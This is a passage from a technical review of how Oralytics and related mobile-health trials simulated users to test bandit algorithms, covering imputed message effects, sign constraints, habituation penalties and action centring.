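Assumptions shared by the simulator and the algorithm are especially hard to test, because they create no mismatch between the two. *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (Liu, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes an algorithm that decides when to send activity suggestions to cardiac rehabilitation patients in a trial called ADAPT. The suggestions are meant to improve how patients feel about being active, which a weekly survey measures. Experts drew a diagram of causes and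 effects, which the team used in designing both the algorithm and the simulator.

One of the team's assumptions is that patients skip the survey because the app has become a burden, and that once this burden is taken into account, a skipped survey carries no further information about how they feel about exercise. If some patients in fact skip it in the weeks when they most dislike exercising, the algorithm would tend to overestimate how positively they feel about exercise in those weeks. The simulator would not reveal the error, because it generates skipped surveys from the same assumption.

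Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their system relies on the diagram, and they call for sensitivity analyses and checks after deployment to assess "robustness to structural misspecification". A sensitivity analysis could leave the algorithm unchanged but generate simulated patients from an altered diagram, in which disliking exercise does lead people to skip the survey. That would test this assumption, but researchers have to doubt an assumption before they can alter it. Checks on real data depend less on knowing which assumptions to doubt. For example, if the algorithm's predictions for a patient are too high for many days in a row, its model is probably missing something, even if nobody yet knows what.

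## Setting how strongly simulated users respond

The ROBAS studies sent no messages, so the Oralytics team had to *impute* the response to one, or fill in a value that nobody had measured. In the 2022 guidelines, Trella and colleagues advise teams in this position to ask domain experts for a range of realistic effects. To turn such opinions into numbers, the Oralytics team used the weights already in the simulated users' formulas as a scale for comparison.

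### Two guidelines and their formulas

The first guideline is that a message's effect should be at most about as large as that of an ordinary feature. For example, getting a notification should not affect someone's brushing much more than whether it is morning or evening. The second is that responses to messages should vary across users about as much as the weights of those features do.

In the reward-design study, Trella and colleagues apply these guidelines to 13 fitted users. Each user has five feature weights, besides the constant term, for the intention to brush and another five for brushing time. The team did the following calculation once for each component:

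User i's average weight: M_i = (|w_i1| + |w_i2| + |w_i3| + |w_i4| + |w_i5|) / 5

Population effect: Δ = the average of M_i over all users

Spread: σ = the standard deviation of M_i across users

User i's effect size: Δ_i = a random draw from a normal distribution with mean Δ and standard deviation σ, truncated at zero

For the intention to brush, the population effect came to 0.743 and the spread to 0.177. For brushing time, they were 0.227 and 0.109.

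The formulas use absolute values because positive and negative weights would cancel out. If one person brushes more in the evening (a weight of 0.8) and another brushes less (−0.8), the signed average is zero, although the time of day affects both. The formulas leave out the constant term because it would outweigh the others. For someone who brushes for 134 seconds, it could be as large as 4.9 in the brushing-time component.

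But absolute values also turn estimation errors into apparent effects. Suppose a feature has no influence on anyone, and its fitted weights scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 0.5. Their average absolute value will be about 0.4. Absolute values also understate the spread, because the two people with weights of 0.8 and −0.8 count as identical. The formulas can therefore make the average response too strong and the users too similar.

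### One message, worked through

The reward-design simulator gives each user one effect size per component and multiplies it by the sum of five features. These are a constant of 1, the time of day (1 for evening), whether it is a weekend (1 for yes), the previous day's brushing and the day of the study. The team rescaled the last two to be zero for an average day's brushing and at the midpoint of the study.

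Take a weekday evening on day 36, after a day with 240 seconds of brushing. The features sum to

1 + 1 + 0 + 0.53 + 0.01 = 2.54

For a user with average effect sizes, a message then has two effects:

Shift in the log-odds of intending to brush: 0.743 × 2.54 = 1.89

Multiplier for intended brushing time: e^(0.227 × 2.54) = 1.78

If this user skips half of all sessions, the message raises the chance of intending to brush from 50 per cent to about 87 per cent and lengthens an intended session from 120 seconds to 214. Average brushing per session, counting missed ones as zero, rises from 60 seconds to 186. With each session capped at 180 seconds, the average would still be 156.

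An effect this large is hard to believe for a phone notification, and the example is not unusual. At the middle of the study, the features sum to about 1.79 on average across mornings, evenings and days of the week. A message in that average state would still raise the user's expected brushing from 60 seconds to about 142. According to the 2022 guidelines themselves, digital prompts tend to have small effects on near-term outcomes.

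The main trial offers a rough check. ROBAS 3 participants, who received no messages, averaged 63 seconds per session. If messages had multiplied that by 2.4, as in the average state, sending them a third of the time would have raised the average to about 91 seconds, before any habituation. Participants in the main trial averaged about 69 seconds. The two groups came from different populations, so the 6-second difference doesn't measure the effect of messages, but it fits a modest effect much better than a 2.4-fold one.

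The imputed response is so large partly because the guideline limits each weight separately, while the simulator adds several together. On that weekday evening, the constant and the time of day each contribute a full average weight, and the previous day's brushing contributes half of one. The standard for those limits is also generous, because one of the five features behind it is the share of the past week's sessions in which the person brushed, and that feature's weight describes the difference between never brushing and always brushing.

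### The 2024 revision

For the simulator that tested the deployed algorithm, Trella and colleagues kept both guidelines and added a third. Each feature now has its own treatment effect, based on the average absolute weight of that feature alone, and experts decided in advance whether it strengthens or weakens the response. The effect attached to the constant term should be about twice as large as the others. The design document's text describes this doubling, but its formulas omit it. The team also multiplied all the effects by a *shrinkage factor* of one quarter or one eighth, reasoning that messages probably matter much less than baseline features do.

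The table compares the versions on a weekday morning halfway through the study, after an average day's brushing. In that case, every feature except the constant is zero. The 2024 rows use the earlier average weights in place of the refitted ones.

| | Shift in log-odds | Chance of intending to brush | Intended brushing time | Average outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No message | – | 50% | 120 s | 60 s |
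| Reward-design study | 0.74 | 68% | 151 s | 102 s |
| 2024, one quarter | 0.37 | 59% | 134 s | 80 s |
| 2024, one eighth | 0.19 | 55% | 127 s | 69 s |

Because of the doubling, the shift in this state falls to a half or a quarter of its earlier size, not to a quarter or an eighth. The gains of about 20 and 9 seconds are much more believable than a gain of 42 seconds. Outcomes in ROBAS 3 had a standard deviation of 75 seconds, so these gains are about 0.26 and 0.13 standard deviations. *MiWaves Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2024) uses effect multipliers to aim for close to the same sizes, 0.3 and 0.15, in a simulator of cannabis use.

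Separate effects also make the test fairer to algorithms that learn from each user's data alone. With a single effect size, users may differ in how strongly they respond, but their log-odds shift most in the same states, so an algorithm that pools everyone's data loses little by treating them alike. In the 2024 version, one user may respond mainly in the evening and another mainly after a day of good brushing, so a better result from pooling is more informative.

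### How effect strength changes what the test can detect

Candidate algorithms can differ in average outcome only by sending messages at different times or rates. If one candidate sends a message 70 per cent of the time and another 65 per cent, and a message always adds 10 seconds to the outcome, their averages will differ by 0.5 seconds. If a message adds 20 seconds, the difference will be 1 second. In the 2024 tests, each candidate's average over 100 simulated trials had a standard error of nearly 0.5 seconds, so the smaller difference would be easy to miss.

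Stronger effects are also easier to learn. If the noise matches that in the ROBAS 2 regressions and the algorithm sends messages half the time, an effect of 9 seconds needs about 610 decision times to be two standard errors above zero. That is more data than four people provide in a whole trial. An effect of 20 seconds needs about 140 decision times, or one person's whole trial, and an effect of 42 seconds needs about 30, which one person provides in just over two weeks.

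If messages have very strong effects in the simulator, it can be hard to see which candidate algorithms need a lot of data, the weakness that matters most in a small trial. These candidates catch up quickly, and their slow start barely lowers their average outcome. If messages have no effect, every candidate gets the same expected outcome however badly it learns.

In the 2024 results, with the update schedule and the rule for choosing probabilities that the team later deployed, pooling all users beat learning from each user separately by an average of 0.6 seconds at a shrinkage factor of one eighth and 1.0 second at one quarter. Pooling did better in all twelve environment variants. Changing the factor from one eighth to one quarter had a much larger effect on the scores themselves, raising the pooled algorithm's average by 5 to 8 seconds. The scores are therefore a poor guide to how well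 real participants will brush, but pooling was still the better choice when the assumed effects doubled.

Design choices measured in seconds are more sensitive to how strongly simulated users respond. In the reward-design study, the final penalties were 100 seconds for messages likely to tire users. A message that adds 126 seconds, as in the worked example, can still be worth sending after that penalty. If the message adds only 9 seconds, any penalty above 9 seconds rules it out.

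### Imputed effects and fitted effects

Researchers can avoid imputation if they have data from people who received messages. *Replicable Bandits for Digital Health Interventions* fits the treatment effects to the nine Oralytics pilot participants, estimating them together with the baseline weights. Seven features enter both the baseline and the treatment effect, separately for intention and brushing time, which makes 28 weights per person from 70 decision times. The weights have the same prior as in the ROBAS simulators, which keeps an effect near zero unless the data support it. (The simulator also clamps negative total effects to zero.)

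Fitted effects can capture patterns that the experts did not expect, but with so little data they also capture much random noise. Suppose a participant received messages at half of the 70 decision times and brushed about half the time. Even in a model with one constant effect, the estimated shift in log-odds would have a standard error of about 0.48, which is larger than the 0.37 shift in the one-quarter row of the table. Spreading the same data over seven features makes each estimate noisier.

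The pilot results were erratic. The 2024 design document reports a "nonsensical negative effect" of sending a message. Yet in the prior that the team built from the pilot data with experts' help, the expected effect of a message is an additional 53 seconds if the person opened the app the day before. Trella and colleagues' account of the trial lists this prior with a standard deviation of 56 seconds, which shows how little confidence the team had in the estimate.

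Using the pilot to build both the simulator and the prior would have created another problem. In early tests for the 2022 guidelines, the team did this with ROBAS 2 and found that the algorithms hardly needed to learn anything to do well. Imputed effects may be wrong, but the algorithm's prior doesn't already contain them. *Replicable Bandits* avoids this problem because its algorithms start without a prior based on the pilot. It also needs accurate effects less, since its simulations are not meant to choose an algorithm for a trial.

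The main trial provided much better data for fitting. The team fitted effects to 72 of the trial's participants and simulated the trial 500 times. Pooling won again, averaging 69.72 seconds against 69.38. This advantage of 0.35 seconds is smaller than at either imputed strength. The imputed effects seem to have exaggerated the benefit of pooling without reversing the decision, though the new simulator's different users and baselines may also have contributed to the smaller advantage. The difference is easier to detect than in the earlier tests because each average has a standard error of only about 0.05 seconds. The errors are smaller because there were more simulated trials and each contained the same 72 people.

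The trial gives less support to the experts' view, built into the 2024 simulator, that a message has more effect after a day of good brushing. In the trial, the algorithm learned that messages were effective in the evening for people who had brushed poorly over the past week, had received few messages and had not opened the app the day before, but ineffective in the morning for people who had brushed almost ideally, had received more messages and had opened the app. Simulations in which messages had no effect in these states rarely produced such strong patterns. The contrast runs opposite to the experts' view, but the two states differ in four ways, so recent brushing may not explain it.

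## Keeping simulated effects from having the wrong sign

The imputation formulas set how strongly simulated users respond to a message, but without further rules they would also produce users who brush less because of one. The Oralytics team prevents this with *sign constraints*, rules that stop a simulated effect from having a sign the team judges implausible. Trella and colleagues write in the reward-design study that a message "can only have a non-negative effect" on the brushing session that follows. They think a message can do harm only by making the user less responsive to later ones, which the simulator handles with a separate rule.

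*MiWaves Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* and *reBandit* (2024), which presents an algorithm for reducing cannabis use, cite the same belief outside toothbrushing when they set the size of their simulated effects.

### Discarding negative effect sizes

The first rule applies when the computer draws each user's effect sizes. The reward-design study uses a *truncated normal*, which here means a normal distribution with any negative value redrawn. For brushing time, the distribution has a mean of 0.227 and a standard deviation of 0.109 before truncation. About 2 per cent of draws would be negative, or one or two users in a simulated trial of 72, and redrawing them raises the mean only to 0.232. Truncation has almost no effect on the draws for the intention to brush, because only about one in 75,000 would be negative.

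Truncation matters more when users differ more. If the standard deviation equalled the mean, 16 per cent of draws would be negative, and discarding them would raise the mean by 29 per cent. Designers who widen the spread to test an algorithm on more varied users would also strengthen the average response, and could confuse the effects of the two changes.

The 2022 guidelines used an ordinary normal distribution. For users with a zero-inflated Poisson model, the standard deviation for brushing time was 0.163. If the mean was close to the later 0.227, about 8 per cent of these users had a negative effect size.

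### Clamping the response at zero

A positive effect size doesn't guarantee a positive effect, because the simulator multiplies it by a sum of features that can itself be negative. The previous day's brushing counts as negative when it is below average, and the day of the study counts as negative in the first half of the trial. On a weekday morning on day 1, after a day without brushing, the sum is

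1 + 0 + 0 − 0.945 − 1 = −0.945

On a given morning, a user with average effect sizes might have a 50 per cent chance of intending to brush, with an intended session of 120 seconds. Without a further rule, a message that morning would lower the chance to 33 per cent and shorten the session to 97 seconds, so average brushing would fall from 60 seconds to 32.

The team therefore *clamps* the response, replacing any negative value with zero:

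Intention: Z = 1 with probability 1 − sigmoid(g(S)·u − A × max(Δ_Z × H, 0))

Brushing time: Y is a random draw from a Poisson distribution with mean exp(g(S)·v + A × max(Δ_Y × H, 0))

H is the sum of the five features, Δ_Z and Δ_Y are the user's two effect sizes, and max(x, 0) is the larger of x and zero. On that first morning, the user does not respond to the message.

The first line subtracts the effect because its sigmoid gives the probability of *not* intending to brush, so a smaller argument makes brushing more likely. The second line adds the effect because a larger argument there means a longer session.

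The clamp often takes effect. On day 1, H is negative on a weekday morning after any day of below-average brushing. After a day without brushing, it stays negative on weekday mornings until day 34, almost halfway through the trial. It never falls below zero in the evening or at weekends. Many early messages therefore have no effect on the simulated users with the most room to improve.

Constraining the two components separately is also stricter than the belief requires. In the earlier example of hurried evenings, messages add short sessions, which lowers the average length of completed sessions even though total brushing rises. A simulator that doesn't allow a negative effect on the length of completed sessions cannot represent this pattern.

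### A plus sign in the 2022 guidelines

The guidelines have no clamp, and they print the first line with a plus sign where the later papers have a minus:

Z = 1 with probability 1 − sigmoid(g(S)·u + A × h(S)·Δ)

Here h(S) is the list of treatment-effect features and Δ is the effect size, which is positive on average because the team computes it from absolute values. As written, the formula usually makes people less likely to brush after a message. For someone with a 65 per cent chance of intending to brush, a shift of 0.743 in the log-odds would lower that chance to 47 per cent, whereas the later formula would raise it to 80 per cent.

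The published results suggest that the simulation did not work this way. In the version with drift, simulated users miss about 40 per cent of sessions when they receive no messages. If messages made them miss more, the average could hardly exceed 108 seconds, even if every completed session reached the 180-second cap. Yet the best candidate averaged 111 seconds in one of the environments with drift. The plus sign is therefore probably a misprint, or else the program stores the intention effect as a negative number. Checking the simulation code, which the team released, would settle which.

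The guidelines use the same plus sign in the candidate algorithm's own zero-inflated Poisson model. It does no harm there because the algorithm learns the weight from data, and the learned weight can be negative.

### A separate sign for each feature

When all features share one positive effect size, any feature that rises over time strengthens the response to messages. The day of the study rises from −1 on day 1 to 1 on day 70, so users in the reward-design simulator respond more as the weeks pass. The team's experts expected people to respond most at the beginning, so the day of the study needed a negative effect size.

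The simulation in the 2024 design document by Trella and colleagues uses separate effects, so experts could choose the sign of each one. The computer draws each effect from a normal distribution, takes its absolute value, and then applies the chosen sign. Evenings strengthen the response. Weekends do too, because they are less structured. Good brushing the day before weakens the response, because the experts expected people who brush poorly to be more responsive.

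One of the document's guidelines gives the previous day's brushing the opposite sign from the one in the list. The list of signs is more specific and includes a reason, so the team probably followed it. In the main trial, messages appeared effective after poor recent brushing. If the team did follow the list, that result fits the experts' view and conflicts only with the guideline.

Taking absolute values turns a negative draw into a positive one of the same size, which inflates the mean less than truncation does. When the standard deviation equals the mean, taking absolute values raises the mean by 17 per cent, while truncation raises it by 29 per cent. The choice of method matters more in the 2024 version because effects based on one feature's weights usually vary more, relative to their mean, than effects based on an average over five features.

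The table compares the drift versions of the two simulators on weekday mornings. The first column of numbers is in multiples of the user's single effect size. The second assumes that every feature's effect is the same size and that the constant is twice that size, as the 2024 text describes. The columns therefore show when users respond most, not which simulator has the stronger effects.

| Weekday morning | Reward-design study | 2024 version |
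|---|---|---|
| Day 1, after no brushing | 0 (clamped from −0.9) | 3.9 |
| Day 1, after an average day | 0 | 3.0 |
| Day 70, after no brushing | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| Day 70, after an average day | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Day 70, after a day one standard deviation above average | 3.0 | 0 |

Messages work best late in the study on people who have just brushed well in the first simulator, but early in the study on people who have not in the second. An algorithm that learned to personalise well in the first would therefore have learned nearly the opposite of what it needed in the second. This does little harm here because the team used simulation to choose a learning algorithm, not a policy.

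The later version keeps the clamp because totals can still be negative, though the doubled constant makes this less common. The printed formulas omit the doubling. Without it, the response on the last weekday morning of the study would be zero after an average day and negative after a better one.

### Sending becomes the right answer everywhere

Under these rules, a message never lowers a simulated user's expected brushing in the next session, so the best policy for that session is to send to every user in every state. An algorithm needs no features to follow this policy. In the reward-design simulations, where the designers limit the sending probabilities, the algorithm does best on the immediate outcome by always using the highest one permitted, 0.9.

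In such a simulator, a misspecified reward model can do harm in the next session only by causing the algorithm to withhold messages that would have helped, not by causing it to send too many. The test therefore favours candidates that lean towards sending, whether or not they have learned anything about the user. This matters for the deployed algorithm, whose prior put the expected gain from a message at 53 seconds for people who had opened the app the day before. If that prior was far too optimistic, a simulator with the sign constraints could show the harm only through users who tire of messages.

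The 2022 simulator, which had no clamp, posed a harder problem. In the version without drift, and taking the intention effect in its intended direction, the feature sum is negative on weekday mornings whenever a person brushed for less than 54 seconds in total the day before. After a day with no brushing, the sum is −0.46 on a weekday morning and 0.54 on a weekend one. The candidate algorithms had no weekend feature for the treatment effect, so they had to treat weekday and weekend mornings after such a day alike. If they sent messages, they did harm on weekdays, and if they sent none, they lost the benefit at weekends. With a clamp, the weekday effect would be zero, and sending messages on all of these mornings would do no harm.

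The sign constraint removes the cases in which a wrong model leads the algorithm to send a harmful message, which are among the main reasons to worry about a wrong model. Some design choices don't depend on the constraint. Pooling all users' data outperformed the alternatives in the 2022 simulator, where messages could do harm, and in the 2024 simulator, where they could not. The simulators also differ in other ways, but the constraint can't explain pooling's advantage.

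### Whether a prompt can backfire

In the main trial, the algorithm learned that messages were ineffective in some states, but this does not show that they reduced brushing. Trella and colleagues had the algorithm learn from the surrogate reward, so a message could have a negative estimated effect even if it slightly increased brushing. That reward includes a penalty for messaging people who brush well and have had many messages, which roughly describes the state in which messages appeared ineffective. To find out whether any messages reduced brushing, analysts would need to estimate their effect on brushing itself.

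The negative effect estimated from the noisy pilot data is also weak evidence, and neither study establishes that an Oralytics prompt made anyone brush worse.

A message could still lower the recorded outcome in ordinary ways, some of which involve no irritation with the app. According to the 2024 design document, if someone brushes more than once in the period after a decision, only the first session counts. Suppose a prompt arrives an hour before bedtime, and the person brushes at once for 40 seconds and again for two minutes before going to sleep. The recorded outcome is 40 seconds, but without the prompt it would have been 120. The person brushed more, yet the algorithm receives data indicating that the message did harm. The outcome also subtracts the seconds spent pressing too hard, so a message that leads someone to brush more vigorously could lower the score without shortening the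 session.

*Replicable Bandits for Digital Health Interventions* calls immediate harm from a message "nonsensical" in an oral health setting. It keeps the clamp and represents harm by shrinking the user's response to later messages. This is reasonable when the alternative is to trust a negative estimate from a handful of people. A reminder to brush is unlikely to stop many people from brushing that evening, and a simulator full of harmful messages would favor algorithms that are more cautious than they may need to be.

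But when the effects are estimated from data, clamping biases them upward, because it removes the negative errors and keeps the positive ones. If messages had no effect and each person's estimated shift in log-odds had a standard error of 0.48 (roughly what the pilot data allow before the prior shrinks the estimates), the average simulated shift after clamping would be about 0.19. That shift would be entirely noise, yet as large as the constant effect in the weaker of the two 2024 settings.

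A sign constraint can also guarantee that a simulated harm occurs. *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects* (2025) uses a simulator based on HeartSteps, an app that encourages physical activity. The algorithm also decides when to take a measurement, and the paper adds a negative effect of measuring, which lowers the user's engagement. This does harm only if engagement raises the reward. If a user's fitted coefficient for engagement were negative, lowering engagement would improve the outcome, so the paper replaces any coefficient below 0.02 with 0.02. The resulting harm is small, with average standardised effects of 0.010 and 0.039 in the two settings that include it, but an algorithm that ignores it will measure too often and get a lower reward.

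The Oralytics team could similarly test its belief that messages do no immediate harm by adding an environment variant in which a few of them do. The team could choose a plausible case, such as a hurried first brushing that replaces a longer one in the record, and apply it to a small share of users. This would be more informative than removing the clamp, which would put the harm wherever the feature scaling happened to make the sum negative. If the same candidate algorithm still won, the belief would matter little to the choice; otherwise, the team would know that its choice depended on an assumption it could not check against the ROBAS data, which were collected without any messages.

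## Simulating users who tire of messages

A contextual bandit assumes that today's message has no effect on the user tomorrow, but people may start to ignore an app that interrupts them too often. For the reward-design study, Trella and colleagues therefore built simulated users who respond less to messages when they receive too many. They also changed the reward the algorithm learns from to discourage excessive messaging.

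### The habituation rule

The rule uses two averages over each user's past 14 decision times, with more weight on recent ones. The *brushing average* is the person's average brushing quality, from 0 to 180 seconds. The *message average* is roughly the share of those decision times at which the person got a message, from 0 to 1. A user tires of messages in either of two cases:

- Their message average is above 0.5 and their brushing average is above 111 seconds.
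- Their message average is above 0.8, however well they brush.

The team gave good brushers the lower threshold because it thought they were more likely to find messages annoying. After a week without messages, a user passes 0.5 after six messages in a row and 0.8 after ten.

The 111-second figure is the median brushing time in ROBAS 2 after the team capped sessions at 120 seconds. This standard is demanding because missed sessions count as zero in the brushing average. A person whose completed sessions last 138 seconds, the ROBAS 2 average, has to complete more than 80 per cent of all sessions to meet it.

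When a user first meets one of these conditions, the simulator multiplies both of their effect sizes by a factor E, starting at the next decision time. It checks again a week (14 decision times) later. If the user still meets a condition, it multiplies the effect sizes by E again; otherwise, it restores them in full. After three reductions in a row, a user keeps about half of their original effect sizes if E is 0.8 and an eighth if E is 0.5. If E is 0, a single reduction makes them ignore messages for at least a week. Habituation never changes how well a simulated user brushes without messages.

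### Three weeks with one user

Suppose that, without messages, a user completes 95 per cent of sessions and brushes for 120 seconds in each completed one, for an average of 114 seconds per session. Before the user tires, a message adds about 33 seconds if E is 0.5, the user has average effect sizes, and the five features that determine the response add up to 1 throughout.

| Check | Message average | Effect sizes for the next week | Gain from a message |
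|---|---|---|---|
| Morning of day 15 | 0.56 | half | 16 s |
| Morning of day 22 | 0.60 | a quarter | 8 s |
| Morning of day 29 | 0.30 | full | 33 s |

By the morning of day 15, the user has had six messages in a row after eight decision times without any, so their message average passes 0.5. The algorithm keeps sending messages often, and the user's effect sizes halve again on day 22. The algorithm then sends fewer messages, and the user recovers on day 29.

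Once a user has tired, whether they recover or tire further depends only on the averages at the next check. If the app sends six messages right after one check and none for the rest of the week, the message average at the next check is 0.31 and the user recovers in full. If it sends the same six messages at the end of the week, the average is 0.56 and the effect sizes shrink again. A recovering user can go from a quarter of their original response to all of it overnight.

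In the 2024 design document, Trella and colleagues give three reasons why someone might respond less: habituation, the burden of too many messages, and no longer needing a prompt to brush well. The simulator treats all three alike, although the third is a success and a week with fewer messages would not reverse it.

### Charging the algorithm for tiring people

The algorithm learns from a surrogate reward, which is brushing quality minus a cost:

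Surrogate reward: R = Q − C

Cost of sending a message: C = ξ₁ × [brushing average > 111 and message average > 0.5] + ξ₂ × [message average > 0.8]

Cost of sending nothing: C = 0

Q is brushing quality in seconds. Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The weights ξ₁ and ξ₂ set the size of the two costs, also in seconds. A good brusher whose message average is above 0.8 incurs both costs.

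The team still judged the algorithm by Q alone and used the surrogate reward only for learning. They based this on earlier work showing that a limited algorithm can get closer to its designers' goal if it learns from a different reward. An algorithm for HeartSteps, the physical activity app, already had a term for delayed effects. According to Trella and colleagues, that term depended only on past messages, while theirs also depends on how well the person has been doing.

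The cost stands in for a calculation that a bandit leaves out. In a Markov decision process, the Bellman equation defines the value of an action as its immediate reward plus the value of the situation it leads to. Sending a message is therefore worthwhile if

immediate gain from sending > future value after silence − future value after sending.

The right-hand side is how much the message reduces later brushing. An ordinary bandit sets this to zero, so it sends a message whenever the predicted immediate gain is above zero. The surrogate reward raises that threshold to C, which Trella and colleagues call a "crude proxy" for the actual future loss.

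In the example, the sixth message in a row adds 33 seconds but raises the message average above 0.5. If the user then receives seven messages in the following week, each adds 17 seconds less than before, a total loss of about 120 seconds. A penalty of 100 seconds is therefore about the right size.

The penalty comes too late, though. When the app sends the sixth message, the message average is still 0.48, so there is no penalty. At the next decision time the average is 0.56, and the user's response will weaken whether or not the app sends anything. Sending a message now incurs the penalty for the first time, although this message can do little further harm, because at the next check it will be the oldest of the 14 decisions and make up only 4 per cent of the message average.

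The algorithm's misspecified reward model may partly correct this. The cost jumps from 0 to 100 at the threshold, but the algorithm's model is linear, so it can learn only a cost that changes steadily with the message average. In a simplified case with only good brushers, only the first cost, and message averages spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best-fitting line puts the cost at 35 seconds when the message average is 0.4, 47 seconds at 0.48, and 65 seconds at 0.6. The sixth message would add 33 seconds, less than the 47-second cost at 0.48, so the algorithm would hold it back, which is the right decision.

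### Choosing the cost weights

To choose ξ₁ and ξ₂, Trella and colleagues tried every combination of values from 0 to 180 in steps of 20. They tested these 100 combinations with E at 0, 0.5 and 0.8. They ran 100 simulated trials for each combination at each value of E, or 30,000 trials in all, each with 72 users and 140 decision times per user. For each value of E, they drew one heat map of the average user's brushing quality and one of the 25th percentile.

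The table gives the approximate range of scores in each map, in seconds per session, as read from the colour scales.

| E | Average user | 25th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (mild habituation) | 99 to 105 | 72 to 86 |
| 0.5 | 86 to 98 | 60 to 80 |
| 0 (severe habituation) | 84 to 96 | 60 to 76 |

Setting both weights to zero gave the worst score in all six maps. Simulated messages never do immediate harm, so without a penalty the algorithm tends towards its highest permitted sending probability, 0.9. At that probability, a user's message average exceeds 0.8 about 88 per cent of the time, so nearly all users tire.

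The best cost weights were generally higher when habituation was more severe. With E at 0.8, the average user did best with ξ₁ at zero, because the benefit of extra messages to good brushers outweighed the mild habituation those messages caused. A ξ₁ of zero was also best for the 25th percentile, but because users near the bottom rarely brushed well enough to incur the ξ₁ cost.

No pair of weights was best in every case, so the team planned to set both to an intermediate value of 100. In choosing this value, they prioritized the maps where the choice of weights made a large difference and the variants they considered most important.

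These benefits depend on how strongly the simulated users respond before they habituate, since habituation removes a proportion of that response. In the reward-design simulator, where responses were implausibly strong, the best average scores for mild and severe habituation were about 9 seconds apart. The gap was much smaller with the weaker effects in the 2024 design document. In the version without drift, the candidate closest to the deployed algorithm scored 2.6 seconds higher under mild habituation than under severe habituation with a shrinkage factor of one quarter, and 1.1 seconds higher with a factor of one eighth.

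For the main trial, Trella and colleagues lowered the weights to 80 and 40. In the pilot, people who had recently received more messages brushed for longer, which the team took as a sign that no penalty was needed. They did not fully trust this result from nine people, so they kept the penalty, with lower weights that still scored well in simulation.

The pilot result is weak evidence about habituation. The simulator's rule concerns how much an *additional* message helps someone who has already had many. People who have recently had many messages could brush for longer on average, perhaps because those messages worked, and still benefit less from the next one.

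### The same thresholds on both sides

Elsewhere in these tests, the researchers deliberately gave the algorithm a reward model that fit the simulated users poorly, but for habituation they matched the algorithm closely to the users. Simulated users tire when two averages pass thresholds of 111 seconds, 0.5 and 0.8, and the algorithm's penalty for sending messages uses the same averages and thresholds. Both averages are also among the algorithm's features. The experiment therefore shows that penalising messages at the thresholds where users tire works better than not penalising them, which the design of the test almost guaranteed.

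The experiment isn't entirely circular, because it could still have shown that the cost was too crude to help a bandit, given the cost's late timing and the linear reward model. It also informed the team about the size of the weights. But it provides no evidence that real people tire at these thresholds, or that the cost would help if they tire at others.

A fairer test would keep the algorithm's penalty the same and change the users. Some could tire at a message average of 0.3, so an algorithm that sends messages 40 per cent of the time would tire them without incurring a penalty. Others could tire gradually, or take a month to recover. *Assessing the Impact of Context Inference Error and Partial Observability* (2023), for example, uses a step-count simulator with a continuous habituation level that reduces the reward as it rises. Thresholds could also differ from person to person, as effect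 sizes already do.

The most useful variant to add would have users who never tire, which means setting E to 1. None of the three original variants includes such users, so the finding that a zero penalty always did worst comes only from simulations with habituation. If users never tire and messages never do harm, a penalty can only reduce brushing. Researchers could weigh the brushing lost in this variant against the brushing gained in the others to see how much the penalty reduces brushing if the team is wrong about habituation.

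Later Oralytics simulations did not make these changes. The twelve environment variants in the 2024 design document differ in drift, effect strength and E, which again takes the values 0, 0.5 and 0.8, but not in the thresholds. *Replicable Bandits for Digital Health Interventions* uses the same rule with E at 0.5, a value chosen with domain experts, and states that the simulated users and the reward use the same definitions and threshold values.

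The simulator in *Replicable Bandits* loosens the match in one respect by including the message average as a feature in its treatment effect. A simulated user's response can therefore rise or fall steadily with recent messages, in addition to dropping suddenly at the thresholds. The weight of that feature comes from the noisy pilot data.

The main trial could provide better evidence for building a fairer simulator. The algorithm randomized whether to send each message, with known probabilities, so researchers can estimate how much a message changed brushing quality at different message averages.

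## Why an algorithm can learn well from a wrong reward model, and when it cannot

The known sending probabilities help researchers after a trial, but the algorithm can also use them during the trial to keep errors in its baseline model out of its estimated treatment effects. This technique, called *action centring*, lets designers use a crude model of how people behave without messages, but it helps much less if the model of the treatment effect is wrong.

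### Cancelling the baseline

Suppose the algorithm sends a message with probability π in state S. The environment model, with noise added, gives the outcome Y:

Y = B(S) + A × T(S) + noise

Since A equals π + (A − π), this is the same as

Y = [B(S) + π × T(S)] + (A − π) × T(S) + noise

The part in square brackets is the same whether or not the message goes out. The factor A − π is 1 − π with probability π, and −π with probability 1 − π, so its average is zero. Multiplying both sides by A − π and averaging over the random choice therefore removes the bracket. The average of (A − π)² is π(1 − π), which leaves

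average of (A − π) × Y = π(1 − π) × T(S)

Dividing by π(1 − π) gives the treatment effect, and nobody has had to model the baseline.

For example, if the baseline is 60 seconds, the effect is 10 seconds and the sending probability π is 0.75, then (A − π) × Y is 0.25 × 70 = 17.5 three quarters of the time and −0.75 × 60 = −45 otherwise. The average is 1.875, and dividing it by 0.75 × 0.25 gives 10, the effect. A baseline of 120 seconds also gives 10.

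Without centring, a wrong baseline can bias the estimated effect of a message when the sending probability changes along with something the baseline model omits. Suppose people brush for 100 seconds without messages in the first half of a trial and 60 in the second, and a message always adds 10. The algorithm's model has a constant baseline, and halfway through the trial the sending probability rises from 0.5 to 0.75. Over the whole trial, sessions with a message average 86 seconds and sessions without one average 86.7, because more of the messages were sent in the second half, when people brushed less. An ordinary regression would therefore show messages slightly reducing brushing, while the centred estimate would still be an increase of 10 seconds.

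Greenewald, Tewari and colleagues (2017) introduced the technique to bandit algorithms in *Action Centered Contextual Bandits*, with the HeartSteps activity app in mind. They proved a guarantee about *regret*, the total expected reward that an algorithm loses compared with the best policy under the same probability limits. Over n decisions, the regret of their centred Thompson sampling grows roughly in proportion to d²√n, where d is the number of treatment-effect features. The average loss per decision therefore shrinks towards zero, even if the baseline is an arbitrarily complicated function of the state and changes abruptly. With standard Thompson sampling, regret can grow in proportion to n when the baseline changes over time, so the average loss per decision may never shrink.

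The guarantee assumes that the treatment effect is linear in the algorithm's features, with weights that never change, and that the sending probability stays away from 0 and 1. A weekend effect withheld from the algorithm violates the first assumption. The guarantee also describes growth over long runs, so it doesn't show that 140 decisions per person are enough.

In its original form, action centring is noisy. With a sending probability of 0.5, a baseline of 60 seconds and an effect of 10, a single session yields an estimate of either 140 or −120 seconds, even if brushing itself has no random variation. These average to 10, but only slowly. Liao, Greenewald and colleagues (2019), in *Personalized HeartSteps*, reduced the noise by putting a baseline model back in:

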